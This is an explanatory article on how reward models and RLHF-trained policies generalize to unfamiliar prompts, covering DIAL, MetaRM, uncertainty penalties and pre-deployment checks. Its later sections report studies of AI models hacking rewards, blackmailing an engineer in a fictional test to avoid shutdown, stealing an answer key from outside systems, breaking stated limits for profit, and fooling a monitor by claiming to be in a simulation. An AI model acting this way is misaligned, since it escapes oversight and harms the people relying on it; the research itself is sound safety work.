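Suppose the source domain is household questions, where complete instructions should win, and the target domain is questions about locks, where a refusal should win. DIAL could learn to represent complete instructions the same way in both domains, and do the same for refusals. The distance would then be zero, and with a source error of 10%, the formula would put the target error at 10% or less. But if every preference is reversed in the target domain, the actual error would be 90%. Wu and Choudhury didn't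 test such a case, but it follows from their assumption.

DIAL can also fail when the preferences agree. The distance compares the two sets of vectors as a whole, so the loss doesn't prevent good target responses from matching bad source responses. Wu and Choudhury describe this risk for a toy task of picking the odd one out of five foods. If the source task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables, the model can match fruits with vegetables and learn the rule "not fruit". In their experiments with this kind of task, DIAL still raised average accuracy on new categories from 31.8% to 55.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. They suggest using more varied target data to make wrong matches less likely.

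*GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model on unlabeled pairs of responses and then on labeled ones, without aligning the domains. Pre-training on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of summaries gave better results on summaries than pre-training on 100,000 general pairs. But both versions then trained on 5,000 labeled summaries, so the result shows only that unlabeled summaries help when a small number of labeled ones are also available.

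### Spreading out scores that have moved together

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, start from a different symptom. After reinforcement learning, their reward model gave nearly equal scores to different responses to the same prompt. Their method, MetaRM, widens those gaps without new labels:

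1. Sample five responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. For each pair of responses to a prompt, compute σ(|score gap|), and add these values up. The total is higher when the scores are further apart.
3. Take a temporary step that changes the reward model's weights to increase this total.
4. With the temporary weights, compute the ordinary preference loss on the original labeled pairs, and find the direction that reduces it.
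5. Return to the weights from before step 3 and move them in that direction.

According to Dou and colleagues' analysis, this gives more influence to labeled pairs that also help the reward model separate the new responses. The developer then trains the policy against the updated reward model and repeats the process with fresh responses.

Step 2 favors scores that are further apart, whether or not the better response gets the higher one. Scores of 2 and 1 add 0.73 to the total regardless of which response gets the 2. Only the original labels can determine the order, and if they don't determine it for the new responses, MetaRM may make the reward model more confident in a wrong ranking.

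Most of the experiments concern response shift. In those with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the starting model's, using 100 prompts for each comparison. For helpfulness, it preferred the policy's responses on 39% of prompts after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four. On summaries, the policy's win rate peaked at 78% in the fourth round. The developer therefore needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop.

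In one test on unfamiliar prompts, the policy trained with MetaRM won 39% of helpfulness comparisons against a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and lost 18%. On harmlessness it won 40% and lost 26%, but with 100 prompts that difference could be due to chance. Dou and colleagues also showed that the gaps between the reward model's scores for different responses widened on the new prompts, and that its accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset barely changed. They didn't measure its accuracy on the new prompts, so it's unclear whether the wider gaps favored the better responses.

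### Reward models that reason in text

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, often after reasoning about both responses, while the reward models above compute a score directly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports, citing 2025 work, that generative models generalize better to out-of-distribution datasets.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that reasoning helps more as the data become less familiar. It tests a related kind of model, a critic that estimates how likely a policy is to finish a partly written solution correctly. One version outputs the estimate directly, and the other reasons first and then gives a number from 0 to 10. The table shows their squared errors.

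| Test problems | Shift | Direct | With reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (math) | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 (math competition) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The relative benefit more than doubles from familiar to strongly shifted problems, but the largest absolute reduction in error is on MATH-500, where the shift is mild. Both critics had lower errors on AIME and GPQA than on MATH-500, so the rows differ in more than the degree of shift. Predicting success on problems with checkable answers is also a different task from judging which advice is better. The result is a good reason to try a generative reward model on new prompts, but weak evidence of how much it will help.

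More reasoning may not fix errors that come from missing knowledge, such as the maximum dose of a drug. The reward model in *OpenReward* (2025) reasons over evidence it retrieves. After training on 27,000 examples, it did better on out-of-domain benchmarks than two other generative reward models, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM-7B.

### Training on more domains can hurt

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *RM-OPD* that training a generative reward model on several domains can make it less accurate on a new one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. Training on math lowered its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 71.9% to 68.9%, and adding code lowered it to 68.0%. Adding safety data raised safety accuracy to 82.2% but lowered average accuracy across four math test sets by 2.96 points.

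Su and colleagues attribute this to conflicting updates. A change to the shared weights that improves judgments about safety can worsen judgments about math. A reward based only on the final verdict also can't identify which part of the reasoning was wrong.

On ordinary chat, which was not one of the three training domains, the model trained on all three scored 58.14%, below the untrained model's 59.43%. These percentages fit a test set of 387 comparisons, in which case the difference would be five judgments. The drop may well be chance, but there is no sign that training on three domains helped with a fourth.

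Their remedy is to train a separate specialist for each domain. A single student model then writes its own judgments, and the specialist for the relevant domain provides a training signal for every token. With this method, adding safety data lowered the math score by only 0.97 points, and chat accuracy was 60.98%, six more correct judgments than the untrained model. On unfamiliar tasks, the method beat ordinary mixed training by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but did 2.8 points worse on pairs of creative texts.

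### Turning verdicts into rewards

A reward model that judges responses better doesn't automatically produce a better policy. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative and an ordinary reward model on the same labels, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used it to train a policy.

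One suspected problem is how the reward model's verdicts are converted into numbers. The usual method compares each response with a reference response and uses the model's probability that the response is better as the reward. After reasoning, the model is often almost certain, so a slightly better response and a much better one can both get a reward close to 1.

Wang and colleagues instead compare the policy's responses with each other and reward each one for the number of comparisons it wins. If four responses win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, their rewards are those counts multiplied by a constant. This method and a variant that compares responses with a few fixed "anchor" responses raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to as much as 41.3%.

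The gain requires many more judgments than an ordinary reward model, which needs only 16 quick scores for 16 responses. Comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts, sorting takes roughly 64, and comparing each response with two anchors takes 32. Wang and colleagues also repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict, which further multiplies the number of judgments. Counting wins also gives a verdict that barely won the vote as much weight as a unanimous one, which is a drawback on unfamiliar prompts.

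### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

If the reward model can't be improved, the developer can make the policy rely on it less. Several reward models, or one that estimates its own uncertainty as in *RewardUQ*, give each response a mean score μ and a variance s². The developer then trains the policy on

penalized reward = μ − k · s²

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the question about the neighbor's door. Answer A declines and suggests calling the neighbor, and answer B gives full instructions.

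| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5 | |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 | |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Lowest score | 1.9 | 0.5 | A |

B has the higher average score, but the penalty reverses the choice for any k above about 0.13. If all three models had made the same mistake and scored B at 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6, the penalty would be negligible and B would still be chosen.

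In Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a single formula covers all of these rules:

cautious reward = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average runs over the possible scores r. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives exactly μ − s²/(2β), so k is 1/(2β). With β = 1, k is 0.5, as in the table. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β that limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, which leaves one less setting to tune, although nothing requires the two to be equal.

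The normal approximation can give scores that are much too low. For answer B with β = 1, it gives 0.5, while the full formula gives about 1.5. With β = 0.1, it gives −17.5, far below the score from any of the three models, while the full formula gives 0.6. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a small ensemble gives little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

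The paper is theoretical, with no experiments. It also derives a version in which uncertainty raises the reward by the same amount, to μ + s²/(2β). Uncertainty therefore justifies caution only if the developer decides that exploiting a reward model error would be worse than missing a good response.

### What ensembles have achieved

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns higher scores without writing better responses. Coste and colleagues (2024), cited by Hahami and colleagues, found that penalizing disagreement between reward models reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* also reports a reduction, but the policy could still exploit errors that the reward models shared. Using an ensemble's lowest score can work worse than averaging its scores if the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

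*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where the models in an ensemble disagree and where human annotators disagree. This could make the policy avoid responses that people reasonably disagree about, as well as those the reward model can't judge. Caution earlier in training doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) saw more reward hacking after more conservative initial training, though they tested only three settings and their figures are inconsistent.

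The uncertainty penalty works better against unusual responses than against unusual prompts, because a policy chooses its responses but not its prompts. If a prompt is so unusual that the reward model is equally uncertain about every response, the penalty lowers all of their rewards by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of responses and the best policy unchanged.

### Shrinking the influence of a whole prompt

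For unfamiliar prompts, the developer needs to shrink the differences between rewards, not just lower them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer a way to do this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it:

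advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict a range for each reward. It widens or narrows these ranges using held-out data until they contain the true rating about 90% of the time. The width of response i's range gives a noise variance Nᵢ. Subtracting the average noise from the variance of the group's rewards leaves S, the part that should reflect real differences. The new advantage is

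[S / (S + Nᵢ)] · (reward − group mean) / √S

Suppose the rewards in a group have a variance of 4 and every response has a noise variance of 3. S is then 1, and every advantage is half of what GRPO would give. Pan and colleagues' formula therefore reduces the whole prompt's influence, which is what a developer would want for an unfamiliar prompt, although they describe the equal-noise case as ordinary GRPO.

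UARM still counts an unreliable reward fully toward the group mean, so training can continue to discourage a better answer. In the UARM paper's example, a user asks for a brief tip, and a concise answer gets a reward of 8 while a wordy, repetitive one gets 20. The mean reward for the group of four answers is 9, so GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. If the noise variance is 100 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the other three, UARM cuts the wordy answer's advantage to +0.40, but the concise answer's falls to −0.22.

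Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates but not their effect on a policy. On the half of the test examples with the narrowest ranges, UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings and 79% in UltraFeedback's overall scores. Without any uncertainty estimate, the figures for a random half were 36% and 56%. The best competing methods reached 53% and 77%, so UARM's improvement over them is small. The abstract mentions less reward hacking, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves most of that evaluation to future work. The ranges are also calibrated on data from the training distribution, so on unfamiliar prompts they may contain the true rating much less than 90% of the time.

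### Costs and signs of failure

| Option | Cost | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL | Unlabeled prompts and responses, and a training process that can be unstable | The critic can't tell the domains apart, but accuracy on the new prompts is no better than with source labels alone |
| MetaRM | Five responses per prompt, an extra gradient calculation at each step, and repeated policy training | Score gaps widen on the new prompts, but accuracy doesn't rise |
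| Generative reward model | Long judgments, averaging about 4,400 tokens in the final version by Su and colleagues | Training makes it no better on the new prompts than the language model it started from, or its better judgments don't improve the policy |
| Uncertainty penalty | Several reward models or an added uncertainty estimate, and slower learning from good but unusual responses | The penalized reward keeps rising while human ratings of the responses fall |
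| UARM | Ratings instead of simple choices, with a fifth of the training data held out | Ranges built to contain 90% of ratings contain far fewer on the new prompts |

Every check in the last column needs some trusted judgments on the new prompts. A developer with too few labels for training may still have enough for a check, but small improvements are hard to confirm. DIAL's gain across languages, for example, was 4 points. If the old and new reward models differ in correctness on 20% of pairs, reliably detecting a gain of that size takes about 980 labeled pairs. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a serious failure but too large to confirm a 4-point gain.

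## Checking how the trained model behaves on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model affects users only through the policy trained with it. On an unfamiliar kind of prompt, that policy can behave better or worse than the reward model's accuracy suggests, so measuring that accuracy doesn't replace testing the policy on those prompts.

Suppose a reward model scores full instructions for opening the neighbor's door too highly. If policy training includes questions about locks, the policy learns from these wrong scores, and the problem is signal error. If policy training includes only household questions, the reward model never scores an answer about locks, so its mistake has no direct effect. The policy's answer to a question about locks then depends on policy generalization, or how it extends what it learned from other prompts. It may have learned from questions about ladders and bleach to avoid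 harm, and so suggest calling the neighbor.

A policy can also generalize badly from a perfect reward signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The reward was correct on every training level, but the coin was always at the right end. Running right therefore earned the same reward as looking for the coin, and the agent learned to run right instead.

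Language models trained on the same examples can behave differently on unfamiliar prompts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a Llama model different documents about the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Scoring the copies' cheese preferences would not have revealed this difference, even with a reward model that judged cheese perfectly.

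### Does reward model accuracy predict the policy?

*RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with scores between 55.5 and 68.5 on its benchmark. The policies trained with PPO on their rewards all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. Differences of a point between policies may be noise, so it is reasonable to conclude that the 13-point range in benchmark scores made no visible difference to the policies.

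Some reward model benchmarks predict the trained policy's results better than others. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies from the same language model on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on a benchmark about culture explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, the translated benchmark, explained less than 10%.

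A reward model's reasons for its verdicts may matter too. For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the trained policy's performance, compared with 0.947 for a score that also checks the reward model's reasoning. But the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens almost any correlation.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

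Training can make a policy look safe on one kind of prompt and leave it unsafe on another. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from Anthropic, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published in 2025. A model learned reward hacking during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved well beyond the tasks on which it had cheated, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

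The Anthropic team next gave the model RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts, and it stopped misbehaving on chat-like tests. On some agentic tests, where the model works through many steps with tools, up to 70% of the earlier misbehavior remained. At 70%, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of agentic runs before the safety training would still misbehave in 14%.

Both kinds of failure contributed. Rewarding the original cheating was a signal error. The later human feedback could have been correct on every chat prompt and still failed to change what the model did with tools.

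Inoculation prompting worked best of the mitigations in this account. During training, the developer adds a prompt saying that the bad behavior is acceptable in this setting, so that learning the behavior is less likely to make the model untrustworthy in general. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% at Anthropic, which has started using it to train Claude. It worked when the model learned from new attempts it made under that prompt. When the team instead added the prompt to old transcripts and trained on those, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests.

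In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can bring the misbehavior back. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such a prompt, then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when trained on its own responses and 21.6% when trained on another model's.

They also tested whether harmless chat data removes emergent misalignment or only hides it. The misaligned data was insecure code written without warning the user. They asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

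| Model and training | Misaligned answers, plain | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

Testing only with the plain questions would have missed nearly all of the problem in the first two rows. The last row is much less alarming, because 0.41% is about 10 of the 2,400 sampled answers. These models learned by imitating examples, not from a preference signal, so the experiment supports the Anthropic result but does not replicate it.

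In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), a second Anthropic team, reached a similar diagnosis for the company's released models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down, and the team attributes this mainly to gaps in the alignment data. The vast majority of that data was ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat.

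The reward model was also unreliable on these tasks. Kutasov and colleagues built training examples from scenarios similar to the test, and tried selecting responses using scores from the preference model used for RLHF. This worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted language model. They believe the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated about good behavior in these scenarios. So adding agentic prompts to policy training would not have been enough if that preference model had supplied the rewards.

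### Safety that lasts through later training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from agentic tasks. The experiments used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. For example, one asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't specify the new dose, and an untrained agent guessed 1,500 mg.

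Plaut trained four open-weight models with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut measured persistence, the share of the gain from safety training that remained after later helpfulness training. It averaged 84%, with results for single models between 64% and 105%. For example, persistence is 84% if a model's safety score is 1.4 after helpfulness training alone, 2.4 after safety training alone and 2.24 after both. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training. Plaut couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which would also make safety appear to persist.

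The 84% measures how well safety persists under further training, not how well it transfers to new kinds of prompts. The test tasks were new, but they came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so a policy could keep all of its safety on them and still be unsafe on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

Plaut also found that before the added training, the four models scored only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety on a scale from 0 to 3, while GPT-5 scored 2.62. All four had already received safety training from their developers, but it apparently didn't carry over to these tasks.

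### Training on reasons and principles

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The last column gives the average rate of misbehavior across three agentic tests, covering blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Safe actions in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
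| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data contained only chat, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger made up of text about scenarios like the tests. It also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment. Training on safe actions in test-like scenarios lowered the test score but didn't reduce misbehavior on held-out measures, so the score would have misled a developer who relied on it.

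The comparison doesn't prove that explanations made the difference. In one step, Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. When the team skipped this step, misbehavior rose to 19%. The step may have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them.

Li and colleagues separate the two more clearly. They wrote three specifications (documents describing how a model should behave) around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules, matching the second in length. Both longer versions reduced misbehavior in unfamiliar agentic tests. Explanations worked better than subrules against one failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure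 fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

The paper's main method trains a model on documents about the specification before it sees any examples of good behavior. Training on these documents and then on ordinary chat examples cut misbehavior on agentic tests from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on chat examples that included reasoning, left misbehavior at 48% and 14%, respectively. With enough examples, however, the method without documents caught up on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

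In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty in realistic scenarios. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*. Training on health scenarios alone improved results on deception and reward hacking, and training without health or science scenarios improved results on health.

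OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether the effect of training on documents about well-behaved AI lasts through later training and carries over to agentic tasks. The effect lasted in multiple-choice and chat tests but didn't extend consistently to agentic ones. Training on documents alone is therefore not a dependable way to make up for a kind of task missing from the training data.

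Methods other than explanations can also produce transfer. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where breaking a stated limit, such as a cap on paid requests, let it do more real work. The reward measured the work accurately but ignored the limit. In one such task, training raised the share of runs with a profitable violation from 12.5% to 70.8%. When Shen subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for any violation, the share was 0%, and the model still did slightly more work than before training.

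The safe behavior learned this way carried over to release workflows in which approval rules changed partway through. The share of runs that finished the task without a violation rose from 53.1% with the plain reward to 89.1% with the penalty. Transfer was weaker in another test, where training on software repair reduced the violation rate in a resource allocation task from 45.2% to 27.4%. The penalty worked because a program could check every violation, which isn't possible for most advice.

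### A check before deployment

A team can test its own policy for both kinds of failure at once:

1. Before collecting labels, choose several families of prompts and keep them out of all preference data and out of policy training. A family might be a specialist subject, a language, or a type of task with tools. Reserve some families for the final check, because a family stops being unfamiliar once the team has used it to fix a problem.
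2. Run the starting model and the trained policy on every prompt, with the tools and permissions that users will give it.
3. Have a better judge than the reward model, ideally an expert, compare the two results without knowing which model produced them. The judge should also mark serious failures.
4. Score the same results with the reward model, and compare its choices with the judge's prompt by prompt.

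Step 2 matters because a model can give a safe written answer and still act unsafely. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that refused a request in text-only chat broke the rules on the identical prompt once they had tools. Some wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, also argue that asking a model what it would do in a described scenario is a poor guide to how it would act as an agent, since a real agent has to find the relevant facts among emails, files and other distractions.

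The figures below are invented. The second and third columns show how often the reward model and the judge prefer the trained policy to the starting model.

| Withheld family | Reward model | Judge | Serious failures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 80% | 76% | 1% | No problem found |
| Household questions in Swahili | 52% | 74% | 1% | The policy generalizes better than the reward model |
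| Locks and home security | 85% | 40% | 9% | The policy and reward model share a mistake |
| Managing email with tools | 35% | 38% | 12% | The policy generalizes badly, but the reward model can tell |

For the email tasks, the team could add similar prompts to policy training and keep the reward model. Doing the same for locks would reinforce the mistake, so the team needs better labels first. For Swahili, it could damage behavior that is already good.

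Step 4 compares the reward model and the judge prompt by prompt because they could disagree on up to 44% of the prompts even when their averages are as close as those for tenancy law.

The check also needs enough runs and enough families. If a family produces no serious failures in 300 independent runs, the team can be 95% confident only that its true rate of serious failures is below about 1%. At a failure rate of 0.41%, as in the Python-format test, the team needs about 730 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If one family in 20 has a hidden problem, testing 20 random families gives a 64% chance of including an affected one, and raising that chance to 95% requires testing 59 families.

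Some test prompts should resemble parts of the training data that may be flawed. A team that suspects bad examples in its coding data can ask ordinary questions in a coding format. It should also include tasks with a visible grader and a chance to cheat. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model in 80 environments they knew it could exploit. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside systems to steal an answer key, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader.

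A policy may also behave well only because it predicts that a grader will reward good behavior. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of OpenAI o3 checkpoints on documents containing opposite claims about what graders reward. The model's honesty depended much more on those claims late in reinforcement learning than earlier. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a released model.

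Even careful checks before release have missed serious problems. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of the misbehavior in four incidents where Claude models gained access to real systems. In the most serious one, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and a monitor Anthropic later tested on the transcript accepted this reasoning. A judge should therefore also assess the model's actions without seeing its explanation of them.

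OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only during limited internal use of a long-running model. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole task runs before restoring limited access. A team can plan for the same sequence by releasing the policy to a small group first and having the better judge review a random sample of real tasks, including those the reward model scores highly.
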